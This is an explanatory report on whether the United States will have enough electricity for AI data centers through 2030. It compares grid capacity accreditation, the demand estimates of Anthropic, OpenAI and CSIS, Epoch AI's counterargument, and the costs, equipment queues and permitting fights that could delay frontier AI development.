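# US Power Shortfalls for AI Through 2030 and How Far They Would Delay Frontier AI

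## Gigawatts, firm capacity and what a power shortfall is

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that draw electricity day and night. The United States has added data centers so quickly that AI companies, utilities and grid operators disagree about whether it will have enough power for them through 2030. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI models and have the most at stake. If they cannot get the electricity they want, they will run fewer chips, and their next models may arrive later.

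Data centers, including those not used for AI, consumed about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). That share is modest, but its rapid growth is difficult for the grid to handle. US electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, and the rules for joining the grid date from the early 2000s, when it had plenty of spare capacity (*Why American data centers can't plug in*, Works in Progress, 2026).

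### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, and national statistics usually give it in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours. A data center that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

Converting a forecast from terawatt-hours to gigawatts takes more care, because the result depends on how hard the machines run. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW (649 TWh divided by 8,760 hours). They estimate that those data centers will need 148 GW of grid connections, because they assume that a data center uses, on average, only half of the power its connection can deliver. The other half covers redundancy and maintenance. They warn that the 50% figure is poorly documented.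 In one of their scenarios, AI servers run harder when answering users, which raises energy use to 782 TWh but leaves the 148 GW unchanged.

Converting gigawatts into homes can mislead in the same way. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, equates 1 GW with around a million US homes, while Works in Progress equates 1.2 GW with only 313,000. An average household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). That is an average of 1.2 kilowatts, or about 830,000 homes per gigawatt. The Works in Progress figure implies 3.8 kilowatts per home, which looks like a home's demand at a busy hour, the level grids have to be ready to meet.

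### What a power plant counts for

Nameplate capacity is the most power a plant can produce under ideal conditions. A grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, credits the plant with only the power it expects the plant to deliver when the system is under greatest strain. This amount is the plant's accredited capacity, and people in the industry often use "firm capacity" to mean much the same thing.

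PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers an area stretching from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* explains that PJM simulates its whole system, calibrated so that supply falls short on one day in ten years. It then adds a little of one type of plant and calculates how much unserved demand the addition prevents, compared with a plant that never fails. The resulting percentage is called "effective load carrying capability", or ELCC. PJM uses it in its capacity auctions, where it pays plants to be available in a future year. The ratings below come from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* and *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

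| Type of plant | Rating, 2028/29 | Rating, 2029/30 | What 1,000 MW counts for, 2029/30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar farm with tracking panels | 10% | 7% | 70 MW |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 57% | 570 MW |
| Gas combustion turbine | 67% | 59% | 590 MW |
| Gas combined-cycle plant | 78% | 75% | 750 MW |
| Nuclear reactor | 96% | 96% | 960 MW |

Solar gets little credit because PJM expects most shortages in winter, which accounts for about 85% of its shortage risk in the year starting in 2027 and close to 99% by 2031. A four-hour battery loses credit because it runs flat if an emergency lasts longer. *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), explains that once a region has enough batteries to cover every four-hour emergency, the remaining risk lies in longer ones, so another four-hour battery adds little.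 Gas turbines lose credit because they break down and because extreme weather can stop many of them at once. PJM rates a gas turbine at 59%, or 76% if it can also burn a second fuel, which suggests that much of the discount comes from the risk of losing gas supply rather than from turbine breakdowns.

Accredited capacity is therefore an estimate that can change. Between the two auctions in the table, the accredited capacity of a 1,000 MW gas turbine fell by 80 MW, though the turbine itself had not changed. Accreditation also varies by region. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that planners in some congested parts of Texas give additional solar essentially no credit. The operator MISO, whose grid runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, rates plants separately for each season. A national total of accredited capacity adds up numbers calculated in different ways, but it is still a far better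 guide than nameplate capacity.

The operator compares this supply with peak demand, the highest demand it expects in the year, plus a cushion. The reserve margin is the capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. PJM currently aims for 20%, or 120 MW of capacity for every 100 MW of expected peak demand. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) derives this target from the same one-day-in-ten-years standard.

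Those 120 MW are installed capacity, which is close to nameplate. In accredited capacity, PJM's requirement is only about 94 MW for every 100 MW of peak demand. It can be below the peak because accreditation credits each plant with what one more plant of its kind would add in the worst hours, which are mostly in winter, and so understates what the whole fleet can deliver on a hot afternoon. A margin in installed capacity therefore can't be compared directly with a margin in accredited capacity.

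Grid headroom is the capacity left for new customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues define it as total accredited supply minus peak demand and required reserves. A hypothetical region with 55 GW of accredited supply, a 48 GW peak and 5 GW of required reserves has 2 GW of headroom. It can take one 1 GW data center and most of a second, because each new customer also adds to the reserves the region must hold. At PJM's latest ratings, a new 1 GW solar farm would add 0.07 GW of headroom, and a gas turbine plant of the same size would add 0.59 GW.

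### From the meter to the chip

Facility power is all the power a data center draws, and IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI has estimated the losses between the two for a data center at full load, basing its estimate mostly on reference designs from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

In a data center that draws 1,000 MW at the meter, cooling, lighting and electrical losses take about 286 MW, which leaves 714 MW of IT power. The ratio of total power to IT power, here 1.4, is the center's peak "power usage effectiveness", or PUE. Network switches and management computers outside the servers use some of the IT power, leaving 627 MW for the servers. Ordinary processors and other parts inside the servers use about a third of that, so about 410 MW reaches the AI chips, or about 40% of the power the facility draws.

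PUE varies by site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE of 1.2 for Google, Amazon and other very large operators because they cool more efficiently. Across the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, IT power totals 15.1 GW and facility power 19.6 GW, which is 30% more. Subtracting supply measured in facility power from demand measured in IT power would therefore understate a shortfall by about 30% of the demand figure. Both totals are capacities, and average consumption at these sites is typically 60–80% of capacity. The estimates come largely from permits and satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the error for a single site at a factor of 1.4 or less about 80% of the time.

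In a one-gigawatt facility, the 410 MW that reach the chips would run roughly 340,000 of the Nvidia Blackwell chips currently used in these designs, which are rated at about 1.2 kilowatts each. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts prefer to count in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match a site's computing power. On Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW and 1.02 million. With a PUE of 1.4, both have 840,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt of facility power. That agrees with the chip count, since a Blackwell chip does the work of about two and a half H100s. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than either (1,037 MW) but fewer H100-equivalents (818,000, or around 660,000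 per facility gigawatt at a PUE of 1.2), so which chips a developer owns can matter as much as a few hundred megawatts of power.

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by having it learn patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 calculations, according to Ostrovsky. Inference is running the finished model for users. One chatbot reply takes about 100 trillion calculations, which is trivial on its own but adds up across a billion users. Training keeps servers busy, while inference rises and falls with users' activity during the day. Both need the full-size power connection, although Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability in training and 20% in inference.

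Computing has grown faster than power. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives ten months for the power record. At those rates, computing grows 3.3 times in a year and power 2.3 times, so each watt does about 43% more computing than a year before. That is close to the 40% yearly gain in hardware efficiency in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The gap was narrower over 2019–2025, when the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months and their power needs doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

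Better chips have not reduced the demand for electricity, because developers use the efficiency gains to run larger models and serve more users. But better chips also do more computing per gigawatt, so a developer with a fixed amount of power could still raise its computing by roughly 40% a year if it could afford to keep replacing old chips with new ones.

### Four meanings of "shortfall"

People who warn of a power shortfall may mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement about AI's power supply comes from switching between these meanings.

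One kind of power shortfall is a forecast gap, which is expected demand minus expected supply in some future year. Works in Progress reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. Such a forecast is only as good as its estimate of demand, which can rest on speculative requests to connect to the grid. In October 2025, requests from data centers to join ERCOT's grid totaled 143.5 GW, while the highest demand ERCOT had ever served, from all customers, was 85.9 GW.

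Engineers more often use "shortfall" to mean a reserve margin below target, which is a measure of risk. When PJM bought less capacity than its requirement for 2028/29, it said it might still serve all its customers reliably, but with smaller reserves and a higher risk of problems.

For a developer with a finished building, a shortfall usually means a late grid connection. xAI's first Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, and the company brought in gas turbines while it waited for transmission upgrades. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers are not available sooner. Works in Progress argues that the country has no energy shortage, only a shortage of connections. That claim fits Memphis well but seems too strong for regions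 whose reserves are below target.

A high price for capacity normally indicates scarcity, but market rules determine how fully and how soon prices reflect it. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, notes that generators in some regions receive a fee based on forecasts of future demand, so projected AI load can raise household bills before anyone builds a data center. Texas relies less on forecasts in its pricing. It has also added many data centers, and Ostrovsky finds that its prices rose far less than those in PJM's region.

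PJM's capacity auctions show that a region can have a power shortfall in one of these senses but not another. For 2025/26, the price of accredited capacity jumped from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day, even though the reserve margin of 18.5% was above the 17.8% target. For 2028/29, the margin was 14.7%, below the 20% target, but a cap held the price at $325, slightly less than the previous $333.44. Neither auction's results show when a utility in Ohio would connect a developer's building.

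The four also affect AI differently. A late connection delays computing directly. A higher price delays it very little, since electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI chips. A thin reserve margin matters to a developer mainly if the operator responds by refusing new customers or cutting them off when the grid is strained. The shortfall that matters for estimating a delay is the gap between the power AI developers would use by a given date and the power they can get by then, from the grid or from their own plants.

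By that definition, how many gigawatts could be missing in 2028 and in 2030? How many months would the shortfall delay frontier developers?

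## The view that the United States will not have enough power for AI

Some AI developers and policy researchers think the shortfall will be large unless the federal government acts quickly. The most detailed case is in *Build AI in America* (2025) by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The paper estimates that the US AI sector will need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028.

### How Anthropic reached 50 GW

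Anthropic based its estimate on the power needed for a single training run, which it expected to require a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It assumed that a handful of American companies would each need about as much, which gives 20–25 GW for frontier training if there are four or five of them. That is roughly twice New York City's peak demand, according to Anthropic's summary. The company then added at least as much again for inference.

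If training and inference use equal amounts of power, together they need 40 GW with four developers and 50 GW with five. To reach 50 GW with four developers, inference would have to use 30 GW, one and a half times as much as training. The claim of "at least" 50 GW rests more on three outside estimates for 2028, all of them higher. SemiAnalysis forecast 56 GW of IT power for AI in the United States, or about 73 GW at the meter if sites lose as much to cooling and electrical equipment as those Epoch AI tracks. The research institute RAND projected 117 GW for AI worldwide. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, so its share would be about 55 GW. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected 74–132 GW for all US data centers, including those that do no AI work. Forecasts had risen quickly since 2023, when the equipment maker Schneider Electric expected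 AI to need only 14–19 GW worldwide in 2028.

The projected size of the largest training site looks about right so far. xAI's Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle site each had roughly 1.2 to 1.3 GW of facility power in November 2026. If the largest site's power keeps doubling every ten months, the rate Epoch AI has measured, it will pass 2 GW around May 2027 and 5 GW around the middle of 2028. But that trend covers only the largest site, so it doesn't show that four or five companies will each have a 5 GW site in the same year.

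The allowance for inference looks less reliable. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), drew estimates from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. They imply that paying and free users accounted for at most about a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use made up the rest. If the whole sector divided its power that way, inference would add only 10–13 GW to the 20–25 GW for training, for a total of 30–38 GW.

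That total is probably too low. The 20–25 GW covers only the largest training runs, and research computing also includes many other experiments. Anthropic told investors that its customers wanted more computing than it could supply, so the shortage may have limited inference. Other companies, with more users, may divide their computing differently. Still, Anthropic's own spending does not show the even split that its estimate assumed.

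The 50 GW is also more a requirement than a forecast. Anthropic reasons that the United States must keep pace with global growth in AI to stay at the frontier, and it expected to use 5 GW for one training run only "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential". If the country has 35 GW for AI in 2028, that won't prove the estimate wrong, because the missing 15 GW could be the shortfall Anthropic warned of. The test is whether developers would have had the chips, money and customers to use the other 15 GW.

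### Why the power would come too late

Anthropic's argument is about time rather than a lack of fuel or money. A frontier data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a site meant for 2028 needs its permits by 2026. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, and US makers of transformers and circuit breakers can take about three years to deliver. The country built 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year in 2010–2014.

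Anthropic also did not expect developers to do without the grid entirely by 2028. A 5 GW training site would need more on-site generation than even the largest US nuclear plants provide, which is 4 to 4.5 GW. Anthropic thought developers could build some plants on site and start at partial capacity while they waited for the rest of their power.

What Anthropic asked of the government follows from these delays:

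- Lease military and Energy Department land to developers, since state and local zoning does not apply there.
- Review the environmental effects of data centers once, in general, before anyone picks a site.
- Use existing federal powers to approve short transmission lines in place of state regulators.
- Help utilities cut connection times to two or three years, for example by connecting customers sooner if they agree to use less power on strained days.
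- Guarantee loans to makers of grid equipment, and keep public reserves of turbines and transformers.

As a last resort, the president could order utilities to connect critical sites under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put national defense needs first in the civilian market. Anthropic thought the executive branch could do most of this without new laws. The federal energy regulator has at least acted on connections, ordering six regional grid operators in June 2026 to defend or reform their rules for large customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

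### What Anthropic has said in 2026

Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* (February 2026) repeats the 50 GW figure without the 2028 date, putting the need at "at least 50 gigawatts of capacity over the next several years". It also says that training one frontier model will "soon require gigawatts of power", where the earlier report had said 5 GW in 2028. A short post about household bills may be less precise than a policy report, so the vaguer wording is weak evidence that the company has changed its mind. But the date matters, because a grid that could not supply 50 GW by 2028 might be able to by 2031. KOAA's *Amid rising power bills, Anthropic vows to cover costs* (2026) overstated the need by reporting 50 GW of "additional" capacity, when Anthropic meant the total, including data centers already running.

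Coverage of Anthropic's October prospectus gives no new national estimate to replace the 50 GW figure, but it does describe the company's own power risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* (Raimonde, 2026) reports that the company told investors its efforts to secure power may meet regulatory hurdles. According to *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu* (2026), from the Czech technology site smartmania.cz, the company said that some of the data centers it relies on run on dedicated gas plants, and that developers without secure fuel and pipelines would delay or abandon planned sites. It also noted that New York has paused state permits for large new data centers and that Texas can cut off large customers in an emergency. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in 2025 to build in those two states.

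Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a delay is. But the companies were writing to investors, and a company selling shares has no obvious reason to exaggerate its obstacles. Raimonde also reports a concrete case from September 2026, when Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events beyond a company's control, after local opposition and regulatory setbacks complicated its search for power at a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI.

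Anthropic's contracts suggest that its demand for power has grown since 2025. Investor research by 22V Research (2026) adds up the company's announced deals and finds growth from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade. If one developer used that much, the whole sector would need far more than 50 GW in 2030. However, the total is based on agreements, and an agreement for chips does not include a grid connection.

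### OpenAI's 100 GW a year and the comparison with China

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year in a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025. The target covers ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of retiring plants as well as AI, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50 GW. OpenAI itself planned much less, with nearly 7 GW across its announced Stargate sites toward a commitment of 10 GW. Lehane presented the 100 GW as an ambition and did not derive it from a forecast of demand.

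The letter's main argument is that the United States is adding power capacity much more slowly than China, which OpenAI calls the "electron gap". In 2024, China added 429 GW and the United States added 51 GW. The target would roughly double the American pace but leave it at less than a quarter of China's. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) points out that China's 2024 additions equaled a third of all existing US capacity, and that China has 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States has none. Anthropic makes the same comparison and attributes part of the gap to permits, which typically take three to six months in China. It does not recommend copying the Chinese system, which it says has laxer standards and officials who skirt environmental reviews.

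These are nameplate figures, and they overstate the gap in firm capacity. Anthropic took its total for China from a report on the country's record year for solar and wind. At PJM's latest ratings, "100 GW a year" would provide 7 GW of firm capacity if it were all solar and 75 GW if it were all combined-cycle gas. China's new plants also serve its whole economy, including a huge industrial sector, and training a model takes more than electricity. The comparison is good evidence that a large country can build quickly, but much weaker evidence of how much AI computing China will have.

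### Electricity as the main limit

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the most general form of the argument in 2025. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* says that AI's three inputs are chips, data and electricity, and that electricity limits US computing the most.

CSIS bases its case partly on how developers behave. They choose sites by "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait for electricity, and care much less about the price. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait can be as long as seven years. In Memphis, xAI rented gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. CSIS also claims that the largest operators could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned. If that was true across the industry, more chips would not have helped, but CSIS gives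 no figures for how many chips sat idle. The Memphis case can also support the opposite conclusion, since xAI got its power by paying more.

The rest of CSIS's evidence concerns firm capacity. US nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. When CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the national fleet, the growth disappeared, because wind and solar farms had replaced coal plants that count for much more. The 30 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind added in 2024 would count for only about 5.6 GW at those ratings. CSIS concludes that the country has almost no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm supply in the same region. It admits that using one operator's ratings for the whole country is rough. Its demand figure of over 80 GW of data centers by 2030 comes from SemiAnalysis, which also supplied one of Anthropic's three outside estimates,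 so the two reports are not fully independent.

CSIS thinks the shortage is avoidable. Developers built more than 220 GW of gas plants in 2001–2005, and annual US electricity use grew by about 800 TWh in the decade to 1991, roughly what CSIS expects those data centers to use in a year. It considers the engineering manageable and blames policy, although it notes that gas turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028.

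In September 2025 RAND warned more cautiously that AI's power needs alone "may well exceed" the net capacity available on the US grid by 2030. It added that companies without reliable and affordable power would find moving abroad more appealing. RAND also listed fixes and expected several of them to free tens of gigawatts each by 2030.

### The argument step by step

These organizations differ in their numbers and their confidence, but together they make one argument. Each step needs different evidence.

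| Step in the argument | Evidence that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| AI computing must keep growing quickly | Demand forecasts, chip production, and developers' revenue and financing |
| Power use grows along with computing | Gains in chip efficiency, and how much power data centers actually draw |
| US supply grows slowly | Grid forecasts, reserve margins and capacity auctions; restarted reactors, batteries and flexible demand; on-site generation |
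| China's supply grows quickly | China's additions in firm capacity, and the chips it has to use them |
| US development therefore slows or moves abroad | Estimates of how missing gigawatts reduce computing, and how less computing delays new capabilities |

Whether the United States runs short of power for AI does not depend on what China builds. The comparison with China is meant to show the consequences of a shortage, and it matters most to readers who care which country leads in AI.

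The last step combines the loss of US sites with a delay to frontier AI, but the first can happen with little of the second. If a developer builds a 2 GW site in the United Arab Emirates because it can't get power in Virginia, the United States loses the site, but the developer's next model may arrive almost on time. Frontier AI is delayed only if the developer can't get the power soon enough anywhere else. Anthropic and OpenAI write mainly about American leadership, so their warnings could be right about the United States and still overstate the delay to AI.

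The developers would also gain from the policies they request. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, so faster permits and connections would be very valuable to the company. Lehane asked Congress and the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers, which would directly reduce OpenAI's costs. OpenAI also funded the CSIS report, as CSIS discloses at the end. These interests give the companies a reason to choose high estimates of demand and low estimates of supply, but they don't make the estimates false. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which doesn't sell AI, also projected high demand for 2028. Even the low end of its range was 74 GW, although that includes ordinary data centers.

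## The view that AI developers can buy their way past the grid

Other analysts agree that most of the obstacles Anthropic and CSIS describe are real but doubt that they will hold AI back for long. AI developers can afford to pay far more for electricity than other customers, so these analysts expect them to find other sources of power when the grid can't supply enough. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) makes this case for the country as a whole. In 2026, SemiAnalysis, whose demand forecasts Anthropic and CSIS both used, made a bolder version of the case for developers that build their own power plants.

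### Where Epoch AI expects the power to come from

Epoch AI responds to the contrast with China by arguing that decades of flat US supply do not prove the country is unable to build. If Americans had wanted much more power than they could get, the price should have risen, but after inflation it has barely changed in twenty years. The stable price is good evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about how quickly utilities and equipment makers can speed up after decades of little growth.

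Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need 30–80 GW by 2030, and it tested its argument against a more demanding 100 GW. Adding that much over four or five years would mean growth of 2–3% a year, which the country last saw around the 1980s. Epoch AI counts on these sources:

| Source | Starting point | What it could provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural gas | Over 100 GW of new US capacity by 2030, from older forecasts | About 80 GW at peak demand, for all customers |
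| Solar | 200 GW over five years, at 2024's pace | About 40 GW of data center capacity |
| Flexible demand | Data centers give up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use | 76 GW (126 GW if they give up 1%) |
| Batteries | Growth of about 20 GW a year | 100 GW by 2030, mainly to support solar |
| Geothermal | Hundreds of megawatts by 2028 | 40 GW by 2035 |

Gas, solar and flexible demand alone add up to nearly 200 GW, twice the 100 GW Epoch AI was looking for. But much of the new gas and solar will serve other customers, and Epoch AI says it does not know how much would go to AI. It also counts about 80% of gas nameplate capacity and 20% of solar as firm, which looks generous. At PJM's latest ratings (59–75% for gas and 7% for solar), the 120 GW from those two sources falls to 73–89 GW. Even if AI took all of that, it would not reach 100 GW, so the conclusion depends on flexible demand or on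 more construction than the forecasts assume. Epoch AI itself worries that nobody knows how flexible demand would work at anything near that scale.

The case that construction could exceed the forecasts is stronger. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, together plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. The United States recently provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. At those shares, perhaps 60–70 GW of the turbines would stay in the country, but AI companies could outbid foreign buyers for more.

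Having enough power nationally doesn't help a developer that needs it in one place. Epoch AI thinks the largest training runs could need 4–16 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, and Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of only about 7 GW. Both expect developers to split training across several sites if they have to. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that power problems will add "months — but not years" to construction times.

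### What a gigawatt costs and what it earns

The argument for paying more for power is that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI modeled a typical US site with 1 GW of IT power, running Nvidia Blackwell servers entirely on grid electricity. The modeled site costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives.

In the model, the computing equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and cooling and other losses add 14% to its electricity use. The site therefore uses about 7.1 TWh a year (1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours). At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.59 billion, or 7% of the total.

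In SemiAnalysis's *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power and that a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from inference.

| For 1 GW of IT power | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Chips and buildings, up front | $30–50 billion |
| Everything except electricity, per year | $7.9 billion |
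| Electricity at the ordinary price, per year | $0.6 billion |
| Electricity at twice the price, per year | $1.2 billion |
| Off-grid power plant, up front | $5 billion |
| Revenue lost in a year of waiting, on SemiAnalysis's estimate | Up to $100 billion |
| Revenue lost in a year of waiting, at a tenth of that estimate | $10 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the site's yearly cost by only 7%. The ordinary price may be too low for newer sites. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn estimates electricity costs at $1.3 billion a year. That is more than the table's electricity cost at the doubled price, but still small beside $47 billion of equipment and construction. Some developers now also save money by tolerating more downtime and leaving out backup generators, which cost about $1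 billion per gigawatt according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

The $100 billion figure is an estimate from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on power equipment and data centers. No company has reported earning that much per gigawatt. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) bases the figure on a simulation of how much text a cluster of Nvidia chips could process while running a leading AI model on coding tasks, priced at the rates OpenAI and Anthropic charge business customers.

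Average revenue per gigawatt would be much lower, because developers also need computing for training and research. Anthropic's prospectus implies that at most a third of its computing serves users. If that third earned SemiAnalysis's rate of $100 billion per gigawatt a year, the average across all computing would be $33 billion. Prices would also have to fall as capacity grew, because 100 GW earning $100 billion each would bring in $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of US economic output.

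A tenth of the estimate is therefore a useful test. It is close to the $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt that *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) gave for an AI cloud company, which rents chips to tenants who sell the AI services. The next table shows what a developer gains by starting a year sooner. Fuel for the off-grid plant would be an additional cost.

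| Developer's situation | Gain at $100 billion a year | Gain at $10 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and buildings already paid for; electricity at twice the price | $98.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Nothing bought yet; electricity at twice the price | $90.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Nothing bought yet; $5 billion plant scrapped after one year | $87.1 billion | Loss of $2.9 billion |

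At SemiAnalysis's revenue figure, paying for speed makes sense in every case. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a developer could recover the cost of the plant in 20 days. At a tenth of that revenue, recovering the cost takes at least six months, which is still quick, and a developer with idle chips should pay almost anything for power. But at that lower revenue, a developer that can postpone buying its chips gains little by hurrying, and it loses money on a plant it needs for only one year. The last row is the worst case, because in practice the developer could keep the plant as backup or sell it.

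The lifespan of the chips matters more than the price of power. If the chips last only three years, the site would cost about $13 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, so with $10 billion of revenue it would lose money even if electricity were free.

Rents for computing give some evidence of what speed is worth. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos assume an ordinary rent of about $12 billion a year for a gigawatt of computing, but say the rate can reach $50 billion for large amounts available within months. The extra $38 billion is more than 60 times the cost of doubling the electricity price. These figures come from SemiAnalysis too. But *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid*, by Energy Innovation, a policy group that favors clean energy, also finds that high capital costs make data center owners willing to pay more for power than existing customers are.

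### Equipment that money cannot hurry

Developers who are willing to pay more may still have to wait for gas turbines, as Holbrook and colleagues report that the first open delivery slots are now after 2030. Epoch AI argues that developers can buy different machines. Small turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than the efficient plants utilities prefer, but they can be running 18 to 24 months after the order instead of 36 to 48. Developers have also turned to piston engines, which are in less demand from utilities, and the engine maker INNIO plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030.

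The International Energy Agency (IEA) is less confident. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that bottlenecks tightened even as five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in a year. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, adds that manufacturers expect to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. Because a factory can outlast a boom, its owner may care more about orders in 2035 than about high prices today. Epoch AI also suspects that uncertainty about future demand has held back spending on power. If so, AI companies may have to guarantee purchases for many years, a much larger commitment than paying double for electricity.

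Companies also buy each other's places in turbine manufacturers' queues, which gets the buyer a turbine sooner but gives the country no extra turbines. Holbrook and colleagues cite one such sale at 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. Epoch AI expects AI companies to buy orders from other users like this. That would help the AI companies, but if the seller is a utility, the grid loses a plant that might have supplied another company's data center.

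If the lack of a turbine were all that kept a developer from making $100 billion a year, an early slot should sell for many times the turbine's price. The 46% premium suggests that buyers have good alternatives, as Epoch AI argues, or that they lack the permits, pipelines or chips to use a turbine right away. One sale isn't enough to tell which.

The companies most willing to pay for off-grid power may be unable to pay early enough. A developer has to put down deposits on equipment before it can offer a believable schedule, but lenders want a committed tenant before they provide the money, and tenants want to see the schedule before they commit. Holbrook and colleagues think this blocks many projects. It should be less of a problem for xAI or Microsoft than for a small developer hoping to build a site and rent it to them.

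### Permits and opposition

Money is less help in getting permits than in getting turbines. Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus in New Mexico meant for OpenAI, would have 1.3 GW of IT power. In November 2025 the developer applied for air permits for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under the limit that triggers a full review. The proposal drew 7,155 public comments, and state officials decided to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew its applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less pollution. The state supreme court halted the new permit process in August and refused in September to let it resume.

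Each year of delay would cost the campus $13 billion in revenue even at a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate. The developer had a strong reason to pay for a faster decision, but it could not legally pay anyone for one.

Epoch AI comes closest to answering this objection with the example of xAI, which ran gas turbines before it had permits for them. For its second Memphis data center, xAI put the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Choosing a state with looser permitting rules works well for a developer that has not started building, but it does little for one already committed to a site and contracts.

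Paying more can also create opposition. Ostrovsky, who still thinks the country will "probably" produce enough power for AI, reports that nitrogen dioxide pollution rose sharply near xAI's first Memphis site after the company installed turbines. He also cites a market monitor's finding that data centers caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. Developers may not mind that increase, but households do, and they can vote for politicians who promise to stop new data centers. Epoch AI's 2025 article does not directly address this opposition. It treats regulation as a real but manageable obstacle, though New York's pause on permits shows that a state can block large new sites altogether.

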